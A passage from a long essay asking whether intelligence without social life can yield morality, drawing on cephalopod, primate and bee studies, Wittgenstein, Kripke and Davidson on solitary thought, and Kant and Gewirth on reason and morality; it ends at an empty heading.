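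Part of the disagreement is about how to measure brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. In their own causal analysis, neocortex size predicted group size. That fits the idea that a species needs a large enough neocortex to manage a large group, but it doesn't show that large groups made brains grow.

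Brain size is also only a stand-in for intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a study by MacLean and colleagues that tested behaviour directly, in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder by reaching round the side. The researchers then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food. Species with larger brains did better, but group size was not a strong predictor of performance.

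The social theory probably explains some of the intelligence of primates, but it does badly as a rule for all animals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) mentions African mole-rats and reptiles in which the solitary species have larger brains than the social ones. It also cites a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall, but nearly all the studies in that analysis were of mammals and birds.

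### Octopuses and their relatives

The best exceptions are the cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Octopuses solve problems, find their way around, use tools and sometimes play. They come closer than any other intelligent animal to an agent that has never been social. A mother octopus typically guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch, so her young never learn anything from her. Most then live alone for a year or two and die after a single period of breeding. They resemble Hume's self-sufficient beings in many ways, but differ in that they sometimes eat each other. Basava and colleagues found reports of cannibalism for 21 of the 79 cephalopod species in their sample, and no information for most of the others.

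In 2019, Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed that modern cephalopods became intelligent because their ancestors lost their external shells. Without shells, the animals could move faster and spread into many new habitats, but they were soft and exposed to fish and other predators. Selection then favoured those that could hide, switch between defences and work out how to extract prey from crevices, all of which an animal can do alone.

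Basava and colleagues tested the ecological and social explanations against each other. They collected brain measurements for 79 species and read 3,933 papers for information on how each species lives. They estimated how strongly each factor is associated with brain size, allowing for body size and for how closely the species are related. On their scale, the effect of body size is about 0.75. Living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied than in open water, had an effect of 0.58 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.07). Living in schools had an effect of −0.26 (−0.60 to 0.17), so the schooling species had, if anything, slightly smaller brains. The schooling estimate was much the same when they left out the octopuses and compared only squid and cuttlefish.

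This is good evidence that social life did not drive the evolution of large brains in cephalopods. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' "asocial brain hypothesis" that solitary animals evolve large brains where individual learning gives them access to plenty of calories. The hypothesis predicts a weak, absent or negative relationship between brain size and sociality, so only a clearly positive one would have counted against it. The link between brain size and habitat could also run the other way, with larger brains allowing a species to live on the seafloor. The measurements leave out the arms, which contain most of an octopus's neurons.

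### Cuttlefish that wait

Cephalopods have some of the psychological abilities that theorists connect with morality, including self-control. Boehm thought that humans became better at self-control because bands punished people who couldn't restrain themselves, and Fitouchi and his co-authors think that people value it as the mark of a good partner. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found it in cuttlefish, which have neither bands nor partners, in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021).

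Researchers adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and have two. Each cuttlefish saw two chambers, one with a snack it could have at once and one with food it liked better behind a door that would open later. As Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'* explains, when the animal approached one chamber, the researchers immediately took away the food in the other. The cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds, which is comparable to some large-brained vertebrates. Sometimes they turned away from the snack, as if to avoid temptation. The ones that waited longest were also better at learning which of two signals meant food, and at relearning when the researchers switched the signals. Only six juveniles took part, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* adds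 that another two refused.

Schnell has suggested that the cuttlefish's patience is a by-product of camouflage. A cuttlefish spends most of its time sitting still and hidden, and it exposes itself to predators whenever it feeds, so it benefits from coming out only for food worth the risk. If she is right, self-control can evolve without other animals to reward or punish it.

Cuttlefish can also use what they remember to plan a meal. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes an experiment in which one kind of prey reappeared at its usual place after an hour, while the kind the animals preferred reappeared elsewhere only after three hours. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago.

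So a cuttlefish has at least a little of each of the three abilities that Ayala thought produced the moral sense, if preferring one food to another counts as a value judgement. But nothing suggests that it judges itself. Waiting two minutes for better food shows some prudence, but a cuttlefish that gives in and eats the worse food shows no sign of thinking that it should have waited. Ayala could fairly reply that cuttlefish are too far below the level of intelligence at which he thought a moral sense appears, but then they cannot support his theory either.

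### Octopuses that punch fish

The day octopus, *Octopus cyanea*, shows the behaviour that looks most like enforcing a norm. It often hunts on coral reefs with several kinds of fish. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 of these hunts in the Red Sea during about 120 hours of diving, and reconstructed every animal's movements in three dimensions. Goatfish explored the reef and had the most influence on where the group might go, while the octopus determined whether and when the group moved. If the octopus stayed put, fish that had set off tended to turn back.

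The octopus feeds by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or coral and feeling underneath for prey. The researchers recorded how often it did this and for how long.

| Octopus hunting | Times it covered a spot, per 100 seconds | Average seconds each time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| With blacktip groupers | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| With blue goatfish | 2.4 | 13.8 |

In a separate field experiment, octopuses stayed longer on structures that contained food than on empty ones, so longer stops probably mean more prey. They also nearly always covered structures that fish had already attacked, which suggests that they use the fish as scouts. Sampaio and colleagues conclude that an octopus with goatfish succeeds more often for less effort. The claim about success seems right. But multiplying the columns shows that the octopus spends roughly a third of its time covering the reef in all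 three cases, so the saving in effort is less clear.

Blacktip groupers contribute much less. They mostly wait for the octopus to flush out prey, then try to grab it. Octopuses sometimes punched fish with an explosive movement of one arm, and blacktips were the main target. They punched more when blacktips were in the group, and less when blue goatfish were there or when the group was covering more ground. No fish attacked an octopus.

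The punching looks like punishment of freeloaders, and Sampaio and colleagues call it "partner control". A simpler explanation is that the octopus is driving off a blacktip because it is a competitor. Either way, each punch protects the octopus's own meal. To show that octopuses have something like a norm, researchers would need to see one hit a grouper for robbing a goatfish when the octopus had nothing to gain, and nobody has reported this. In Joyce's terms, the octopus may well be annoyed by freeloaders, but there is no reason to think it regards freeloading as forbidden.

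The hunts also make octopuses a less clear example of a solitary animal, because the fish are almost hunting partners. The researchers believe that day octopuses can handle these interactions without having practised with other octopuses. That may be true, but the researchers filmed wild octopuses whose earlier lives nobody had followed, and these animals could have practised with fish.

### Orangutans, potatoes and grapes

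Orangutans are much closer to us. Adults spend most of their time alone or with dependent young, and in the wild they seldom share food or form alliances. But an orangutan stays with its mother for years, so it is at most an isolated agent. Orangutans can help us learn whether a species needs a history of cooperation to care about fair treatment.

In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys hand over tokens in exchange for food. A monkey would usually accept a piece of cucumber, but if it saw the monkey next to it get a grape for the same token, it often refused the cucumber or threw it back. Many people saw this as a primitive sense of fairness. Researchers call it inequity aversion, and Brosnan has argued that it evolved together with cooperation, because an animal that notices when it gets less can look for a better partner.

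Brosnan, Flemming and colleagues (2011), in *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) do not Form Expectations Based on Their Partner's Outcomes*, gave a similar test to five orangutans at Zoo Atlanta, using pieces of plastic pipe as tokens. The low reward was potato and the high reward was a grape or sweetened cereal, depending on the pair. The researchers varied who got which food, who had to work for it, and whether there was a delay. There were eight conditions, each with up to two sessions of 50 exchanges. The orangutans sometimes refused, so they weren't willing to take just anything, but they refused no more often when a partner got the better food than when both got potato. These five lived in social groups at the zoo, so if the result is reliable, their ancestors' way of life is more likely to explain it than their own.

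Brosnan and colleagues thought that cooperation probably mattered more than living in groups. Squirrel monkeys, which live in groups but cooperate little, didn't object to unequal rewards. Other species fit this idea less well. In *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species*, marmosets, which raise their young cooperatively, didn't object. The suggested reason is that they depend on one another too heavily to risk quarrelling. This may be correct, but if cooperation explains both why capuchins protest and why marmosets don't, it's hard to say what would count against the theory. In dogs, *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion* found no link between how cooperative a breed is and how strongly it objects to unequal rewards.

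A larger problem is that the capuchins and chimpanzees may not object to inequity at all. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) used the original data from 23 such studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations, to examine whether an animal refuses because a partner is doing better or because it has just seen a grape it isn't getting. Many of the studies had conditions that separate these two explanations, such as putting the grape in an empty cage.

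| Comparison | Change in the odds of refusing | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, against all other conditions | 29% higher | 3% lower to 72% higher |
| Better food on show, whoever gets it, against no better food on show | 67% higher | 11% to 160% higher |
| Partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | no change | 32% lower to 41% higher |

(The percentages are converted from the coefficients that Ritov and colleagues report.) The animals seem disappointed rather than indignant. However, the last interval is wide, so a moderate effect of the partner could still exist. The analysis also left out dogs and all experiments in which the animals had to work together. Studies that used equivalent procedures with people did find an effect of the partner beyond disappointment.

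*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens et al., 2025) reports tests of six bonobos and pools the results with an earlier study, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. In a second study, either a person or a machine handed out the food, with or without a partner present. If bonobos refused because they were disappointed in the person, they should have refused more when a person was in charge. They refused most when a machine gave better food to a partner, which suggests they were reacting to inequity. But they did not show this pattern when a person handed out the food, even though a person had done so in the first study. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference.

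What the orangutan results show therefore depends on the results from other primates. If chimpanzees and capuchins are not averse to inequity, there is no difference between cooperative and solitary primates to explain. If bonobos are, inequity aversion may still have evolved with cooperation, but the token-exchange experiments in the meta-analysis included only nine orangutans.

Even if an animal reliably protested when it got less than its neighbour, that would fall short of a norm of fairness, which also applies when it gets more. No orangutan in Atlanta ever refused a grape because its neighbour had got potato. *Inequity aversion in dogs* also points out that refusing food is an odd form of protest. A person who rejects an insulting share in the ultimatum game leaves both players equal, with nothing, but a capuchin that throws away its cucumber ends up with nothing while its neighbour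 keeps the grape.

### Bees that police each other

Social insects live in groups but have small brains. A honeybee has about a million neurons, against roughly 500 million in a common octopus, yet its society is more tightly organised than any ape's. Bees learn and navigate well, and are cleverer than people used to think, but nobody supposes that they discuss how to behave. Darwin credited hive-bees with a sense of duty only when he imagined them with human minds.

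Real bees nevertheless enforce something like a rule. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers find these eggs and eat them, while sparing most of the queen's. Hamilton's idea of relatedness explains why. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 1/4. If the queen has mated with n males in equal shares, the worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

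1/8 + 1/(4n).

If a queen mates with one male, her workers' average relatedness to their sisters' sons is 3/8. Their relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, so they should prefer their sisters' sons. With two mates, both figures are 1/4. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and with ten, workers' average relatedness to their sisters' sons is only 0.15, so a gene that makes workers destroy each other's eggs can spread.

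To police breeding, a worker bee needs only to tell the two kinds of egg apart, probably by smell, and eat one kind, though the behaviour can look like the enforcement of a law. Bees, like ants, are therefore evidence against the claim that group life is sufficient for moral capacity. Their policing also makes the octopus's punches weaker evidence of morality, since an animal can punish others without any idea of an offence.

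Insects don't fit the social theory of intelligence very well either. Because workers divide the labour, each one might need a smaller brain as the colony becomes more complex. Basava and colleagues report that tests of the theory in insects have given inconsistent results, partly because workers in some species specialise for life, while those in others move through all the jobs as they age.

### Too few clever loners

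Cephalopods are fairly strong evidence that a good deal of intelligence can evolve without much social life, at least up to the level of an octopus. Human-level intelligence might still require social life. The mathematical model behind the asocial brain hypothesis also has a narrow range of conditions in which brains and knowledge keep increasing each other, as seems to have happened in humans, and in that range animals learn almost everything from one another. If the model is right, a solitary animal could evolve the intelligence of an octopus but would be unlikely to evolve that of a person.

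Counting each octopus species separately also overstates the evidence. No octopus in the sample lives in schools, and they probably inherited their solitary habits from common ancestors, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. They also differ from us in nearly everything else, including how long they live and whether they have language. If octopuses have no norms, the reason could be their solitude or any of these other differences. Orangutans pose the opposite problem because they are so closely related to us. If one showed something like guilt, it could have inherited the capacity from more sociable ancestors or acquired it from its mother.

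One octopus that plainly judged its own conduct would be stronger evidence than any number that showed no sign of doing so, but researchers have hardly looked for one. Their experiments on fairness and punishment all measure how an animal responds to a partner, so they could not detect a standard that a solitary animal applied only to itself. It is hard to see what a better experiment would measure, because a cuttlefish that ate the snack right away one day and waited longer the next might have reproached itself, or might only have learned that waiting brings better food. Wedgwood raised the same doubt about Darwin's dog.

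## Could a mind that never had company think at all?

Some philosophers would say that an octopus, however well it solves problems, has no beliefs, because nothing can have beliefs without dealing with other minds. Intelligence includes the ability to form accurate beliefs, so if they are right, every intelligent agent must have had company, and we could never find one of the two proposed sources of morality, intelligence and group life, without the other.

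The main arguments, from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, concern what it is to think or to mean something. Psychologists have made a different claim, that human children learn to reason by talking with other people. That could be true even if another kind of mind could think without ever meeting anyone.

### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about addition in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

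x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The sceptic grants that you remember everything you ever did or thought, and asks which of those actions or thoughts shows that you meant plus.

You could say that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But you have only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You could say instead that you were always disposed to answer 125. There are three problems with this:

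- Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so your dispositions run out before addition does.
- A person who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call this a mistake, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she means some other function and has got it right.
- A disposition determines what you will say, and the question was what you should say.

Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by comparing a person's disposition to add with a glass's disposition to break. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, so perhaps a person can be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass wouldn't have to change to be there, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With a brain like that she could also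 beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't say she is disposed to beat him now.

On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about a person considered alone settles what she means. Instead, we say that she means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this practice involves a community of speakers. Without one, there would be no difference between the right answer and whatever answer seemed right to her.

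But the community has also done only finitely many sums. If quus fits every sum I have done, a similar function fits every sum we have all done, and we could all make the same mistake, such as forgetting to carry. Blackburn made this objection in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984), and it seems decisive if the community is supposed to make answers correct. Kripke could deny that it does and say he was only describing when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. In that case, the only thing he has shown a solitary person to lack is somebody else to say what she means.

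Kripke may not have meant to exclude a solitary speaker. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, reads him as allowing that Crusoe speaks a language if a society could count him as a member, even if he never meets that society. On that reading, someone who grew up alone could still speak a language, as long as there are people somewhere who could count him as one of them.

### A Crusoe alone from birth

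Wittgenstein also argued that there could be no private language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he meant a language that nobody else *could* understand, because its words name sensations only the speaker can know about. A language that others could learn would not be private in this sense, even if only one solitary person spoke it. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Only the man's own impression connects the sign with one sort of sensation, so whatever seems right to him is right, and the word "right" has no use. Consulting his memory is like buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that a story is true.

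If a Crusoe who had been alone from birth named the birds on his island, he could look at the birds again, and a visitor could learn his names for them. His case therefore differs from that of a private language, which only its speaker could understand. The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* treats the claim that a person who has always been alone could not have a language as a separate thesis.

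A. J. Ayer argued in 1954 that a Robinson Crusoe who had always been alone could invent a language. Suppose Crusoe scratches a cross on bushes whose berries make him ill. One day he finds a cross on a bush he has often eaten from safely, sees that he mistook it for another kind, and rubs the cross out. He seems to have corrected himself. The objection that he has only his own powers of recognition to rely on applies to everybody, as Ayer pointed out. If I check my use of a word by asking you, I still have to recognise what you say, so all checking ends with something that somebody simply recognises.

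Hacker (2010), in *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again*, recalls that the Crusoe question later faded from discussion, as philosophers realised that Wittgenstein's target was sensation-words cut off from any behaviour that expresses the sensation, until Kripke revived it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took Wittgenstein to mean that other people must be able to learn a practice, though nobody else need take part in it. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, quotes them at length but disagrees. He thinks a person who was always alone could no more have a language than carry on a trade.

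Malcolm relies partly on Wittgenstein's notes, which describe a caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall and a thrush that keeps repeating a phrase. Neither is following a rule. If one chimpanzee scratches a mark in the earth and a second scratches a row of them, the first isn't giving a rule and the second isn't following one. But they could be if the first taught the second, with demonstrations, failed attempts, rewards and punishments. Malcolm concludes that someone who has always been alone lacks the background of instruction and correction that rules require.

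The caveman and the thrush do only repeat themselves, but Crusoe corrects himself when he goes back and rubs out the cross. Malcolm doesn't explain why correction has to come from somebody else. His best reason is that a solitary person's marks would mean nothing apart from what he did with them, so he could never use them wrongly. That may be true of marks he makes for fun, but Crusoe uses the crosses to avoid getting ill, and he can't decide which berries will make him ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise based on chess, which is essentially a game for two, although people sometimes play against themselves. Language could be essentially social in the same way and still have a few solitary speakers.

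*On the Impossibility of Solitary Persons* agrees with Malcolm and argues further that an individual who was always alone could not be a person, because persons need a first-person perspective and could not develop one without language. The argument depends on language being social, so anyone who thinks Crusoe could invent a language can reject the conclusion.

### Davidson's superdog

Davidson thinks that a creature needs a second creature to communicate with before it can have any thoughts. He doesn't think that speakers have to share rules. If one of the last two people in the world spoke Sherpa and the other spoke English, he says, they could still come to understand each other. He tests the need for a second creature on a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss.

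Weiss imagines Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth. Arthur has no language and has never met anyone, and we watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire. This time the metal softens enough for him to shape it. Weiss thinks Arthur must have reflected on his own beliefs.

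Arthur is a never-social agent, and a very clever one. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised then he has beliefs, but complains that Weiss's description takes for granted what he needs to prove. Davidson's own argument is roughly this:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised, which involves realising that something it believed was false.
2. To realise this, it needs the concept of a belief, and so the idea that things may not be as it thinks they are.
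3. It can get that idea only by communicating with another creature.
4. So a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, and not merely startled, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. This seems right about surprise, but it is less clear that every believer must be capable of surprise. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, describes someone who sees a man on a hillside, walks closer for two minutes, and finds a small withered tree. To stay consistent, the walker has to give up a belief, but he can stop thinking there is a man there and start thinking there is a tree without thinking about beliefs.

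Davidson also argues that beliefs come in large sets. When a dog chasing a cat barks at the wrong tree, we say it thinks the cat went up that tree. But to have a belief about a tree, the dog would need many others, such as that trees grow and that they burn, and we don't know how to tell whether it has them. By his own account, this suggests only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". The argument is weaker against Arthur than against the dog, because Arthur knows a good deal about metal and fire.

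The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Davidson admits he doesn't know how to prove. He offers an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground could tell which direction things were in but not how far away they were. To find out, he would need to sight them from two places, as a surveyor does. Davidson says we get the idea of an objective world in the same way, by comparing our own view of a thing with someone else's. He calls this triangulation.

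But the man who is bolted down needs to be able to walk, not to have a companion. Ludwig makes the corresponding point about error, that one thinker can supply both points of view at two different times. If the walker on the hillside has the concept of a belief, he has a use for it when he sees that he was wrong two minutes ago. Ludwig adds that having a concept may only require being able to apply it if the occasion arises. If so, Arthur might need to be able to communicate, but he would not need to have ever met anyone.

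Davidson could object that the walker's second look is only another reaction, with no more authority than his first. But the same is true of another person's reaction. Davidson accepts that other people can be wrong, and claims only that disagreeing with them makes the idea of a mistake possible. It is hard to see why disagreeing with one's own earlier judgment couldn't do the same.

Davidson's other argument concerns what a thought is about. A dog learns to salivate when a bell rings. We say it is responding to the bell, but we could just as well say it is responding to the vibrating air or to events in its own nerves, since either would make it salivate without a bell. He thinks nothing about a single creature can decide between these descriptions. Now suppose a child learns to say "table" from an adult who sees the same tables. If we trace the causes of the child's and the adult's responses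 outwards, the two lines meet at the table, so that is what the child is talking about. A creature that had always been alone would have only one line, and nothing would make one point on it, rather than another, the object of its thought.

Ludwig objects that two creatures' responses have too many causes in common. When two people watching the news cry out at the same moment, the common causes include the picture on the screen, the signal, the studio and whatever happened in the world that day. If they both respond to a cow, they also both respond to whatever produced the cow. So a second creature helps to rule out causes inside one creature's head, but not causes further back than the cow. We settle on the cow because humans naturally notice cows. If we may rely on what comes naturally to the creatures when there are two of them, it's not obvious why we can't when there is only one. Arthur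 can also walk round his piece of metal and hit it from several sides, so that the light reaching his eyes changes while the metal stays where it is.

Given these objections, it is reasonable to say that Arthur has thoughts, but watching him more closely would not persuade Davidson. He points out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one's behaviour by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That explanation would be useful but false, and Davidson thinks the same is true when we explain animals' behaviour this way. Even if he is right and Arthur has no beliefs in the strict sense, Arthur can still discover that a bigger fire softens metal and act on the discovery. People who think that morality comes with intelligence could ask whether something that capable would begin to hold itself to standards. Davidson would say no, because he thinks moral convictions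 require language. But this reason isn't specific to morality, since he would also deny that Arthur can think that it's raining.

### Children without conversation

Lev Vygotsky and George Herbert Mead thought that human reasoning begins as conversation. Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist whose *Thought and Language* came out in 1934, studied how young children talk to themselves while they play. He argued that this talk turns into silent inner speech, whereas Jean Piaget had thought it died away as children became more sociable. Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves almost twice as much when he made a task harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil they needed, which suggests that the talk helps them think. They did it much less when he put them among children who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. This suggests that they did not yet clearly distinguish talking to themselves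 from talking to others.

Mead, an American philosopher, held that a child learns to think by learning to respond to its own words and gestures as other people would. In a game such as baseball, a player has to keep in mind what everyone else on the field expects. The child eventually adopts the whole group's attitude towards it, and in Mead's view this is how it acquires a self. The idea is close to Smith's mirror, but Smith was explaining moral judgement and Mead was explaining thought in general. Mead allowed that someone who already had a self could spend the rest of his life in solitary confinement and go on conversing with himself.

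Neither theory implies that a solitary creature can't think. Vygotsky was impressed by experiments in which chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to reach fruit. He held that practical intelligence and speech have separate origins and come together in early childhood. His theory is about the kind of thinking people do in words.

Severely isolated children might seem to offer a test. Genie, a girl in California, spent most of her first thirteen years shut in a room, where her father punished her for making noise. After her rescue in 1970 she learned many words and did well on some tests of visual and spatial ability, but she never mastered ordinary grammar. Isabelle was about six when the authorities in Ohio found her in 1938. She had lived in seclusion with her mother, who could neither hear nor speak. Isabelle caught up with other children within about two years.

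These cases are good evidence that children need conversation to develop normally, and they suggest that it may matter when the conversation starts. They can't show what a mind would be like without any company, because no human infant survives without someone to feed it. Genie had a family, and Isabelle had her mother. Genie had also been beaten and malnourished, so we can't tell how much of her difficulty came from a lack of conversation. And human children have evolved to learn from adults, so the harm they suffer without them is poor evidence about animals that haven't, such as octopuses.

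Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are in some ways more informative, because many of them are well cared for. They often invent their own gestures, and the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow found that these are structured more like a language than their parents' gestures are. So a child can invent a good part of a language without being taught it. But these children have people to gesture to, so they don't show that someone alone from birth would do the same.

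### Correct answers and decent treatment

If all these objections fail and thinking does require company, then an agent that has never had company can't have a morality, because it can't think at all. But that wouldn't show that those who do think have moral norms, because these arguments concern norms of meaning and belief. A man who says that 68 + 57 is 5 has made a mistake, but he hasn't wronged anybody. A torturer wrongs his victim even if he uses every word correctly and reasons soundly about how to cause pain.

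Philosophers responding to Kripke disagree about whether meanings create real obligations to use words correctly. Kripke himself makes a conditional claim, that if I intend to keep to what I meant by "plus", I should answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. An obligation to use words correctly would still be very different from an obligation to be kind.

The company Davidson requires doesn't have to be friendly either. To interpret someone, I have to assume that she is fairly rational and mostly right about her surroundings, but I can assume this about an enemy, and I need to if I want to deceive her. Davidson even finds a primitive form of triangulation in schools of fish, where each fish reacts to the others and to the world. By that standard, an octopus hunting with goatfish takes part in triangulation too.

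Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who draws on Hegel, sees a closer connection. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of what they and others are committed to. When I say the ice is safe, you may rely on my word and hold me responsible if I am wrong. Brandom thinks I can choose whether to make a claim but not what the claim commits me to, because if I could choose that too, I would not be bound by anything. Other people have to be able to hold me to that commitment. They can do so only if I recognise their authority, and they are responsible to me in the same way. On this view, all norms, including those of arithmetic, depend on people recognising one another.

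Brandom compares this with wanting to be a good chess player. I can decide whom I regard as good, but those people then determine whether I count as good. If every norm rests on a relationship like this, anyone who can think already grants at least some others authority over him, and that looks like the beginning of respect. Christine Korsgaard, who also draws on Wittgenstein, argues that reasons are public.

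However, people can recognise someone's authority on one subject and deny it on every other. Wealthy Romans had enslaved Greeks teach their sons. A father could defer to the tutor on grammar, expect his son to do the same, and sell the tutor the next day. A follower of Hegel would say that the father's recognition was defective, because he accepted the tutor's judgement without treating him as an equal. That is a fair moral criticism, but the defect did not stop the father from speaking, reasoning or learning Greek.

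## Does reasoning alone commit an agent to morality?

The Roman father could reason well about grammar and prices while treating his son's tutor as something to sell. Some philosophers would say that he was still making a mistake in reasoning, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to treating other people decently. They think that an amoralist, an agent that reasons well but gives moral considerations no weight, is inconsistent, whether or not it notices or cares. They don't claim that clever people behave well, or that every clever animal would evolve a conscience.

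If they are right, morality binds every agent that can reason about what to do, including one that has never had company.

### Kant and the false promise

Kant argues in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that a moral law, such as "Thou shalt not lie", must hold for all rational beings, not only humans. He concludes that its basis must lie in reason itself rather than in human nature or the circumstances in which humans live. On this view, Darwin's clever bees would be under the same moral law as we are.

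Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, as a stone does when it falls, but that only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. A person who decides what to do acts on a principle, which Kant calls a maxim, and the maxim includes both the action and its purpose. Korsgaard illustrates this in her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, with a case from Plato. "I will refuse to return your weapon, because I want it for myself" and "I will refuse to return your weapon, because you have gone mad and may hurt someone" describe the same action, but only the second is a good maxim.

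Kant's test of a maxim is whether you could will it as a universal law. In one of his examples, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay it, but also knows that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to. The test runs roughly as follows:

1. The man's maxim is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, although he knows he can't.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim, as reliably as stones fall.
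3. In that world nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend money because of one.
4. His plan works only if the lender believes him. So he can't consistently will that he should act on the maxim and that everyone else should too.

Kant objects that the man who makes a false promise relies on a rule he expects other people to keep, but exempts himself from it. Kant isn't predicting that one false promise will destroy people's trust in promises, which it almost certainly won't.

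A clever cheat could agree with all of this. He wants everyone else to keep their promises, so that people will believe his false ones. He contradicts himself only if he has to act on principles he could will for everybody, and Kant recognised that this requirement needs a further argument, from the concept of a rational will.

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), considers an argument that reasoning does commit an agent to morality. On this argument, a rational agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. While it does so, it is not looking at things from the standpoint of its own desires or anyone else's. Its standpoint is therefore impartial, and it should see itself as making rules that suit all rational agents.

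Williams thinks reasoning commits us to an impartial standpoint when we decide what to believe, but not when we decide what to do. If I ask whether strontium is a metal, my question isn't about me, and anyone else who asks it is looking for the same answer. But if I ask what to do, I am asking what I should do. I can step back from my desire for your money, think about it calmly, and find that it is still my desire and that I still want to act on it.

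### Gewirth's argument from action

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to reach morality without assuming an impartial standpoint at the start. He began with what any agent needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument of his main book, *Reason and Morality* (1978), which we can set out from the point of view of the agent:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
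2. So I regard my purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to act successfully.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which means claiming a right to them.
6. The ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
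7. So I must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step 2 means worth the agent's while, not morally good, so a burglar can think it good to break into a house. Freedom means being able to control one's behaviour by one's own unforced choices. Well-being covers life, health and food, things that keep an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed, and things that help those abilities grow, such as education. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth calls the right at step 5 a prudential right because the agent claims it to protect its own interests. It becomes a moral right only when the agent has to grant the same right to others.

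Step 6 blocks an obvious way out. A king might say that he has a right to freedom because he is a king, and so need not grant it to anyone else. But if his subjects deposed him, he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so by the first five steps he would still have to claim the right. His claim therefore can't rest on his being king. Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most persistent defender, gives a general version of this reply in *Williams' False Dilemma*.

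Strictly speaking, the argument's conclusion is that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have these rights, not that all agents have them. Gewirth didn't think this mattered in practice, because agents who can't deny a claim without contradicting themselves have as good a reason to act on it as they could have to act on anything.

### What the computer checked

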